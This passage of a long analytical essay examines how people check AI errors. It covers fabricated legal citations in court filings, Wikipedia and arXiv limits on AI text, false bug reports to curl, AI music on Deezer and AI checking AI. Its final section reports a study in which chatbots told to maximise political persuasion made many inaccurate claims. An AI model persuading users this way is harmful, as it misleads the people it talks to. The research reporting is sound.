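Better models will make fewer errors, so users' ability to spot them should matter less. But people may respond by checking less, like the nurses in the clinic example, which can cancel the gain.

Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and a user checks 90% of the answers. If every check of a wrong answer finds the error, the user catches 18 errors on average and misses 2. An improved model then gets only 4 in 100 wrong. The user notices that checks rarely find anything and starts checking only 20% of answers. The user now catches less than one error on average and misses about 3, which is more than before, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

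Checking less was understandable, because finding one error took five checks with the old model and takes 25 with the new one. At two minutes a check, the time needed to find an error has risen from 10 minutes to 50, which is too much for a film date but not for a drug dose. The user could have cut the checks from 90 to 50 without missing more errors than before. But users can't tell from the answers how far they can cut before they miss more, and people who find no errors for weeks will tend to cut too far.

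People also get worse at finding things when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task, but if rarity has the same effect there, users will catch fewer errors in the answers they still check than the example assumes.

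However, the example depends on a user who checked nearly every answer at first, and the surveys suggest that few people do. Someone who checked only 30 of the first model's 100 answers would have missed about 14 errors. With the improved model, that person would miss at most 4, even without checking any answers. When errors fall from 20 to 4, anyone who used to check fewer than 80% of the answers will miss fewer errors, even if they stop checking. Rare errors are therefore mainly a problem for careful users, such as hospital staff and accountants. Most other people will believe fewer errors with a more accurate model, whether or not they learn to spot them.

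Fewer errors could still do more harm if people start using a model they trust for more serious things. Someone who asked a chatbot about films in 2023 may now ask it about a lump or a mortgage, and one wrong answer about a mortgage can do more harm than a hundred about films. No study described here measures this harm, so it is hard to say whether the shift to more serious uses has outweighed the gain in accuracy.

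Better source links could help careful users. A link straight to the sentence that supports an answer might cut the time for a check from two minutes to 20 seconds. Finding one error in 25 answers would then take about eight minutes instead of 50. People who gave up checking because it took too long might start again, though the figures on clicking suggest that many wouldn't. A model that declines questions it can't answer helps more directly. Gemini 4 Carbon did not give a full answer to more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions, which is inconvenient, but its users know which questions they still have to look up.

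Employers can also give people a reason to keep checking. Axios describes a March 2026 study in which service workers skipped checks on AI-written material mainly because nobody was watching for errors. Airports have long dealt with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. A company could similarly plant known errors in AI drafts. This would give staff the quick feedback that made the difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but it would add some work, and a planted error might be released by mistake.

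## What fake citations in court show about professionals

Lawyers get much of the feedback that most chatbot users lack. If a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the other side has good reason to look it up, and the judge may then criticise the lawyer in a public decision and impose a fine. Lawyers are also trained to check sources and have a professional duty to do so. We would therefore expect lawyers to learn from publicised AI mistakes if any group does.

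The mistake became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had only limited access to a legal research service, so they used ChatGPT and filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar incidents, they also had to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake decision.

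The programmer Simon Willison predicted at the time that the story would spread widely and "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) called this assumption naive. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better AI to have largely solved the problem by late 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) admits that he was wrong too, although the 100 incidents he counts include suspected and disputed ones.

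### What the count measures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, started the database in April 2025. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Some of the early growth came from adding older cases, but lawyers clearly kept making the mistake after *Mata*. Vaquill, a legal data company, sorted the American entries involving lawyers by year and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

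A rise in the number of cases in the database doesn't establish that professionals became more careless. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was unconfirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those a judge chose not to mention. The count can therefore rise because more people use AI, because judges and opponents check more carefully, or because courts write about the problem more often.

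Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, ten of which contain a fake case, and courts catch five of the ten. Two years later people file 18,000, of which 90 contain a fake case, and courts catch 60. The number caught has risen twelvefold, even though the share of AI-assisted documents with a fake case has halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

To find out whether the real error rate is rising or falling, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings each year. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people make citation errors without AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did something similar for science, checking 111 million references in scientific papers and estimating that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for court filings. It would be a lot of work,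 because if one in 200 filings contained a fake case, a sample of 2,000 would include only about ten of them.

Some researchers have estimated part of the denominator, the number of filings that involve AI. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,600 US federal court complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California.

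These estimates are uncertain. In the Santa Clara study, the same detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection is weaker here because Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, but missed paraphrases may make their figure too low. Complaints also mostly set out facts, while fake cases are more likely to appear in briefs that argue points of law.

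Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a much more reassuring figure: one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher. The figure also counts millions of cases in which nobody used AI, so it is a poor measure of the risk of using AI.

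### The fall in 2026

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and considers hallucinations mostly a technical problem. Use of AI in court filings was probably still rising, so if the decline is real, the rate of errors that courts notice must have fallen even faster.

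The recent figures are incomplete, though. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but at the end of that period it held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the added cases were therefore from earlier quarters, and the totals for recent quarters will probably keep rising. Judges may also have become less likely to write about the problem because it no longer surprises them.

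Tests of the models give mixed support to Charlotin's explanation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users, then checked more than 8,000 citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from versions of GPT-3.5 were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

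Small differences in this rate matter because a brief cites many cases. If each citation has an independent 1.2% chance of being false, a brief with ten citations has about an 11% chance of at least one false citation. At 6.6%, the chance is about 49%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

GPT-5.1 came out before the decline began, so this result doesn't contradict Charlotin. Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent papers. If the improvement comes mainly from the models, then it was AI companies that adapted, and the improvement gives little support to Willison's hope that lawyers would learn from each other's embarrassment.

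### Who gets caught

By October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. American court records are easier to search than most, so this share reflects access to records more than the behavior of American lawyers. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. In Lee's British collection, 64% of the entries involved people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

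Lawyers' share of the American cases has hardly changed. It should have fallen if punishment had taught lawyers to be careful, because bar authorities can discipline them but not members of the public. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the cases involving either group in October 2025, and about 39% of those that Charlotin added over the following year. The comparison is rough, since the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds, but it shows no sign that lawyers learned much faster than people with no legal training.

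Large law firms might have adapted sooner than small ones. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 American cases involving lawyers from June 2023 to October 2025. About half of the 129 firms and offices were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Whether this shows that small firms are more careless depends on what share of court documents they file, which the analysis doesn't cover. If they file 90% of documents, their 90% share of the cases is proportional. If they file 80%, their rate of fake citations per document is a little over twice that of larger firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so at least part of the gap probably exists because there are more of them.

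The analysis also doesn't track firms over time, so it can't show that large firms learned anything. They may have started with an advantage, since they can pay for good research databases and have a junior lawyer check every citation, which was a sensible habit long before ChatGPT. A lawyer working alone with too many clients has nobody to ask and is most tempted to use a tool that could save time.

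### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

Many lawyers now use AI legal research tools that search a collection of real decisions before writing an answer. This makes invented cases less likely, but the tools can still misstate what a real case decided. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Some of the tools have probably improved since then.

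A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave a typical example. A lawyer asks a legal research tool whether Missouri courts recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that they are split and cite a case, but when the lawyer reads the case, it doesn't say what the tool claimed.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted the same change in February 2026, writing that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). In one Texas dispute, a lawyer misdescribed at least six of the cases they cited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025).

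Anyone with a good database can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports an argument means reading it, and perhaps knowing the area of law. Courts will therefore miss more misdescribed cases than invented ones, and a falling count of known errors could partly mean that mistakes have become harder to see. A misdescribed case can also do more damage, because it is more likely to go unnoticed until the judge relies on it.

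The people caught also include some whose job is to check others. Charlotin's entries for January 2026 include a California prosecutor whose filing cited an invented case. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises an investigation reported in the Guardian, describes a barrister in England who relied on a ruling invented by AI in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies. It also describes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. That was misuse of AI rather than a hallucination, but the officer evidently didn't see the problem.

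Judges make these mistakes too. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a judge's order siding with a party who had apparently relied on fake citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, calls it the first known ruling of its kind. The appeal corrected this error, but many people can't afford to appeal.

### Rules, fines and automatic checks

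Courts and professional bodies began with warnings. Individual judges issued standing orders on the use of AI, which apply to every case before them. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published a formal opinion on lawyers' duties when they use AI. Charlotin's database has since gained hundreds of American cases involving lawyers. Pfefferkorn suspects that some lawyers never read the warnings, and that others would sign a statement that AI is unreliable and still file its mistakes.

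Some courts now ask filers to vouch for each document. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. One argument against such rules is that lawyers already had to make sure their filings were accurate, so a new signature adds only a reminder. But a reminder when filing may help a tired lawyer more than a training course taken the year before.

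Penalties have also grown. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest penalty against an American lawyer in the database is about $110,000, but typical payments are much smaller. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found payments in 158, with a median of $3,000, and professional sanctions in 116.

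Payments of this size are unlikely to deter many people on their own. Suppose a lawyer files 100 AI-drafted briefs without checking them, two contain a fake case, and the courts catch one. With a 27% chance of having to pay $3,000, the expected penalty is about $800, or $8 per brief, much less than the time saved by not checking is worth. Suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment are probably stronger deterrents.

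Enforcement also varies widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 for fictitious citations in three filings. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, though one judge wanted a penalty. People who represent themselves often get only a warning.

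Courts reward honesty fairly consistently. In two of the 2026 cases that Vaquill describes, appeals judges wrote that they might have, or probably would have, imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyers had owned up sooner. This gives lawyers a reason to correct an error once someone has found it, but not all of them do. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer who, after the other side exposed six fake cases, called them formatting errors and cited more fake cases, bringing the total to 23.

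Automatic checkers are closer to the filters that worked for email, because they can remove an error before it reaches a judge. Charlotin has built one, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a charity that publishes court records. A court could in principle run a checker on every filing and return any that contains a citation the checker can't trace, much as a mail server rejects a message.

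Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems find errors in legal writing, using 390 short passages, many with deliberate errors. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A newer system, Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model, found only 63% of the errors, but about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. Most of the systems caught more than 80% of invented cases, but none could reliably detect a wrong page number. False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

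Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the systems searched. Of 132 genuine citations missing from it, one weaker model flagged two thirds as fake. Fuller databases belong to companies that charge for access, so people without lawyers, who most need to check citations, are least able to. Canada has less of this problem because a single free site covers nearly all recent court decisions, so a Canadian tribunal could fairly tell someone that checking a citation took only a simple search.

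The legal research companies have also protected their own collections. After Judge Castel attached one of the fake decisions to the *Mata* ruling, the two main services, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly added its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days and now put a warning above any decision that discusses suspected fakes. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited the fake decision, in a ruling about another lawyer's false citations.

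### Who should be liable

Nearly all of these penalties fall on the person who filed the document. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that this is right because lawyers put the fake cases into court filings, even though AI tools may produce them. Clio similarly says that lawyers are responsible for AI's work just as they are for a typist's or a junior colleague's. The argument is strong for invented cases, which a lawyer can detect with a quick search. Penalizing the filer also keeps the duty with someone the court can identify and punish.

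The case for blaming the lawyer is weaker when the supplier has presented its tool as reliable. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for what they sign, but also wants companies to stop overselling legal AI and hiding its faults. Courts have treated reliance on a trusted supplier inconsistently. In January 2026 a California federal judge refused to punish a lawyer whose false citation had come from Bloomberg Law, finding that the mistake was inadvertent. Three months later, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company provides the tool.

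Outside court filings, the person harmed by an AI error may never have used the tool. A Munich court has held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries, according to Voss (2026) in Auton AI News. If a summary wrongly says that a business is a fraud, the owner can't prevent the damage by checking it, and most readers won't check. Google can correct the summary for everyone. The case for supplier liability is therefore stronger here than in *Mata*, where two lawyers could have looked up the six cases they cited.

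Responsibility is harder to assign when people represent themselves. They chose to use the tool and signed the document, but many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they often can't tell whether a real case supports their argument. Making suppliers pay for such errors would give them a reason to build in citation checks. It might also lead them to refuse legal questions, which would leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help than they have now. A narrower duty, such as checking that every cited case exists before showing it to the user, would avoid most of that risk but wouldn't stop the tool from misdescribing real cases.

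## Whether checking can keep up with the volume of AI text

A judge can look up six suspicious citations in an afternoon. Checking gets much harder when AI lets people submit more documents than staff can read, even if the documents are no worse than before.

Suppose an organisation's reviewers can check 1,000 items a day. They keep up while 800 arrive each day. If people start writing with AI and the number doubles to 1,600, the reviewers fall another 600 behind every day. After 30 days, 18,000 items are waiting, and a new one waits 18 days. An organisation can therefore absorb growth for years without visible trouble and then get into difficulty within weeks, so its success with 800 items a day is little evidence that it can cope with 1,600.

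The reviewers could avoid a backlog by spending three eighths less time on each item, but they would miss more errors. A filter that discards half of the incoming items would instead give them spare capacity of 200 items a day, enough to clear the backlog in 90 days. But if 400 of the 1,600 daily items are good and the filter wrongly discards a tenth of them, the organisation loses 40 good items a day. If the volume doubles again, the filter will have to discard more than two thirds of what arrives and will probably lose more good items.

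### Wikipedia's response to AI text

Wikipedia's volunteers can remove crude vandalism faster than vandals can type it, but they don't have this advantage with AI text. The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit and brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

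Wiki Education expected to find invented sources in the flagged articles, but only 7% had any. More than two thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information in the article. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. A reviewer can find it only by reading the sources. Wiki Education believes its staff spent far more time on the clean-up than the students had spent on the articles.

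Wikipedia's usual process for deleting an article requires a seven-day discussion, according to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. That was too slow for text that people could produce in minutes. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete an AI-written article immediately if nobody seemed to have reviewed it. Evidence could include a remark meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about", or plainly fake references. One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, argued that the site needed to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it.

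This rule catches people who did not read what they pasted. It would probably have missed most of the articles in Wiki Education's sample, since 93% of them had no fake sources. Students wrote those articles for a course, however, and may have been more careful than other people who paste AI text into Wikipedia.

The editors then restricted AI text more broadly. A guideline of November 2025, which *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* calls "very spartan", said only that people should not use LLMs to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 the editors extended the ban to adding or rewriting text in existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about LLMs were overwhelming editors. People may still use an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt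 stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language Wikipedia adopted a wider ban, with the support of almost two thirds of voters.

A ban is useful only if someone can find the text that breaks it. Volunteers founded the AI Cleanup project in 2023 to find such text, and Wikipedia has a guide to the typical signs of AI writing. Since September 2026, the site's editing software has also warned people who paste text that contains hidden traces of a chatbot.

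Another rule reduces the amount of checking. Once editors have established that someone has a history of adding AI text, any editor can revert that person's changes without reviewing them, according to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal. Anyone who wants to restore the text must check it first, which may include making sure that the sources support it. Under this rule, editors will remove some accurate work unread, and it may stay out if nobody has time to check it.

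Translation, which the March ban still allows, has also brought invented content into Wikipedia. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate articles with LLMs. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, editors in 2026 found translations with swapped sources, unsourced sentences and paragraphs based on unrelated material. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a book page that did not mention the family. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who checked it, had found errors in the first few translations on a list, so the cases weren't hand-picked, but there were too few to give an error rate.

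The association's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. At 20 articles in 40 hours, a translator has two hours for each, including any time spent reading the sources. The association's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that some of the worst cases came from people who had worked unusually fast. Wikipedia's editors let the project continue under stricter rules. If a translator has received four warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support, one more example leads to a block. Editors may then delete the translator's work, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

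Wiki Education had some success in keeping AI text out of live articles. From autumn 2025, it ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them, and emailed people whose text was flagged. Based on the earlier trend, it expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that term, but only 5% did. By mid-2026, the share of student-written content that Pangram flagged had fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Most of those flags were on drafts and exercises.

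Part of the fall may come from students who learned to disguise AI text. Wiki Education can't rule this out because it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. Unlike most newcomers, its students also have teachers and paid staff supervising them. Across Wikipedia, the effect of LLMs still seems small. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates it at about 1% in certain categories of article.

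### A cap on scientific papers

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

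Some of this growth is good for science, because AI helps researchers write code and analyse data. But moderators have also seen more papers with very little content, and more researchers splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with poor papers. Gault (2026) reports that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

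The site had already tried several other filters. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, when previously an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions that the model left in the text, according to CERN Courier (2026). Like Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule, the ban mainly catches careless people. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, welcomed it in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* but questioned whether penalties would work when there are so many dubious papers.

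On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Submissions still rose about 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports.

A cap like this can only remove papers from people who exceed it. Suppose 35,000 people submit one paper each in a month and another 1,000 submit five each, making 40,000 in total. A limit of two removes 3,000 papers, or 7.5%. If submissions double every two years, they grow by about 3% a month, so the total returns to 40,000 in less than three months. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large research groups can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

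The October record doesn't prove that the cap failed. The total might have been higher without it. If the cap stops the worst papers, moderators' work may also be easier even when the total rises. To find out, arXiv would need to compare how long good papers waited before and after the change. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives the site time to improve its tools.

The cap on submissions also restricts researchers who write many good papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month, and that rejected papers count towards an author's cap. Avasthi also argues that a scientist with AI tools can get from one result to the next in days. If so, the cap will hold back more good work as the tools improve.

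### False bug reports and real ones

People who maintain free software have to read even odd-looking reports of security flaws, because any of them may describe a real way for criminals to break in. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay bounties to people who found such flaws. In January 2026 its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of these payments. The project had received seven submissions within a 16-hour period and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

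Twenty reports in a few weeks is a small number compared with arXiv's, but a small team may need hours to determine that the flaw described in a detailed, confidently written report doesn't exist. The sender may have spent only a few minutes with a chatbot, hoping to be paid. As with spam, one success can make up for many failed attempts, and the recipients bear most of the burden.

LWN, a news site for software developers, describes the milder measures Stenberg had tried. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Ending the bounty removed the financial incentive to send reports, good as well as bad. According to mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted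 reports that had led to fixes. A simple ban on AI would therefore have deprived the project of useful help.

Better AI reduces the number of false reports but can increase the number of true ones, which also take time to handle. Suppose an AI company reports 5,000 real flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, who can fix only 200, or 4%, in the first few months. The share fixed will rise as the maintainers make more repairs, but only if the AI doesn't find new flaws faster than they can fix the old ones.

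The maintainers need to know about every real flaw, so a filter can't solve this problem. Even models that never hallucinated would leave them with this backlog. The maintainers need more people or better tools to write and test the repairs. Until they catch up, criminals with similar AI may find the same flaws.

### When extra volume does little harm

A large volume of AI content is less of a problem where nobody has to look at it. By April 2026 the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). In October Deezer reported nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams.

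In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), Deezer classed 85% of the AI tracks' streams in 2025 as fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play the songs and collect royalties. At that rate, if AI tracks get 2% of all streams, genuine plays of them make up about 0.3% of all streams.

These figures support the argument that limited attention protects people from most bad content, but less strongly than they seem to. Uploads consist of new songs, while streams include decades of old ones. Suppose new songs get a tenth of all streams. If AI tracks made up half of the new songs and were as popular as the rest, they would get only 5% of streams. Deezer's figure of 1–3% is much closer to 5% than to half.

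Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and it credits its own measures for the low figure. Its experience is therefore partly another case of successful filtering. The Star reports that some AI bands on Spotify have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how the music was made.

Musicians can also lose money to tracks that hardly anyone hears. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that several large services pay artists according to their share of all streams. If bots produce 2% of the streams and the service doesn't notice, 2% of the money goes to whoever runs the bots. Deezer says it does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

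Limited attention works best as a defence in ranked feeds, such as playlists, news pages and search results on popular subjects. A 50-song playlist still has 50 songs after someone uploads another million. The service can rank songs by how many people finish or save them, so a bad track stays near the bottom, where almost nobody hears it. This depends on having good material to put at the top, so in a data void, where a search has few relevant results, a single AI-written page may rank first.

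A queue where someone must read every item has no such protection. A court can't ignore a filing for being unpopular, and arXiv can't rank a new paper by readership because it has no readers yet. Every extra item takes up a moderator's time, even if the public never sees it. So AI content can be a serious problem for the people who check it even when it is a minor one for readers. Readers may then suffer indirectly, because good papers arrive late or the checks become less thorough.

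Institutions can make a queue work a little more like a ranked feed by first dealing with people they trust. arXiv's endorsements do something similar, as do email providers when they judge a message by its sender's record. This saves time but makes it harder for honest newcomers to get in.

### Using AI to check AI

Reviewers could also use AI. Programs can cheaply check every item, so humans need to read only the ones the programs flag. Pangram flagged 178 of Wiki Education's 3,078 articles. A research team later ran it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, and it correctly classed all of them as human writing. It did worse on bibliographies and outlines. The team included Sage Ross, the Wiki Education employee who had chosen Pangram.

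However, Pangram detects whether a person or an AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Nearly a third of the articles it flagged did not fail verification, and the staff did not check the sources of the other 2,900 articles in the same way. Wiki Education therefore treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. In July 2026 it was still looking for a tool that could check whether sources support the claims in articles.

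Checking whether a reference exists is easier to automate, because a program can look it up in a database. But when errors are rare, most warnings may be false alarms. A study of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that one in 277 had fake references in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to a brief account by ChatAI. The 2026 rate is about 36 in every 10,000 papers. A checker that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about 32 bad papers and 199 good ones.

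How accurate a checker needs to be depends heavily on what happens to the papers it flags. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would lose six good papers for each bad one it stopped. But the same checker would be very useful if an editor looked at each flagged paper, because the editor would have to look at only 231 papers instead of 10,000.

Few studies have measured how well AI checks whether a real source supports a claim. In the legal test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found most of the errors but raised many false alarms. Better models may have improved on this result, but the test covered law, where databases hold most of the sources, whereas a Wikipedia article may cite a book that no program can read online.

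A checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 statements and gets 100 wrong. A second model that catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, will leave 20. But if half the errors are ones that both models learned from similar training text, the second model will miss all 50 of those. If it catches 80% of the others, 60 errors will remain. A third model that learned the same errors would reduce the total only to 52, whereas an independent one would have reduced the 20 in the first case to 4.

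The Open Knowledge Association now requires its translators to run each draft through a second LLM. Zimmermann told 404 Media that this seemed highly effective at finding possible problems, but gave no figures and said it supplements human checking. 404 Media was doubtful because it had reported on a private school that used AI to check AI-written questions, where internal tests found a failure rate of at least 10%.

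The association's method should avoid some shared errors, because the second model compares the translation with the original article and doesn't have to rely on memory. It could notice a paragraph that appears only in the translation, but it couldn't tell that a page of a book has nothing about the La Bourdonnaye family unless someone gave it the page.

Wiki Education avoids this problem by asking the person who added the text for that evidence. When Pangram flags an addition to a live article, the staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may go back. Someone could ask a chatbot to invent the quotations, but if the source is online, a reviewer can search for the exact words in seconds.

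## When the tool argues, chooses sources and acts

Spam and vandalism do little harm until somebody reads and believes them. That delay gives filters, volunteers and readers time to remove the bad material. LLMs can shorten or eliminate this delay. A chatbot can answer a user's objections as soon as they come up, and it selects the web pages the user hears about. An agent can delete a file or pay a bill before its owner has read anything.

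### Chatbots that argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with an LLM that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

When told simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on average, relative to a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Giving them information about the person they were talking to added less than one point. A conversation with one version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

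The number of factual claims mattered most, but the settings that produced more claims also tended to make them less accurate. In an average conversation the model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, it made 22, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the model more persuasive, since telling it to invent information had no such effect.

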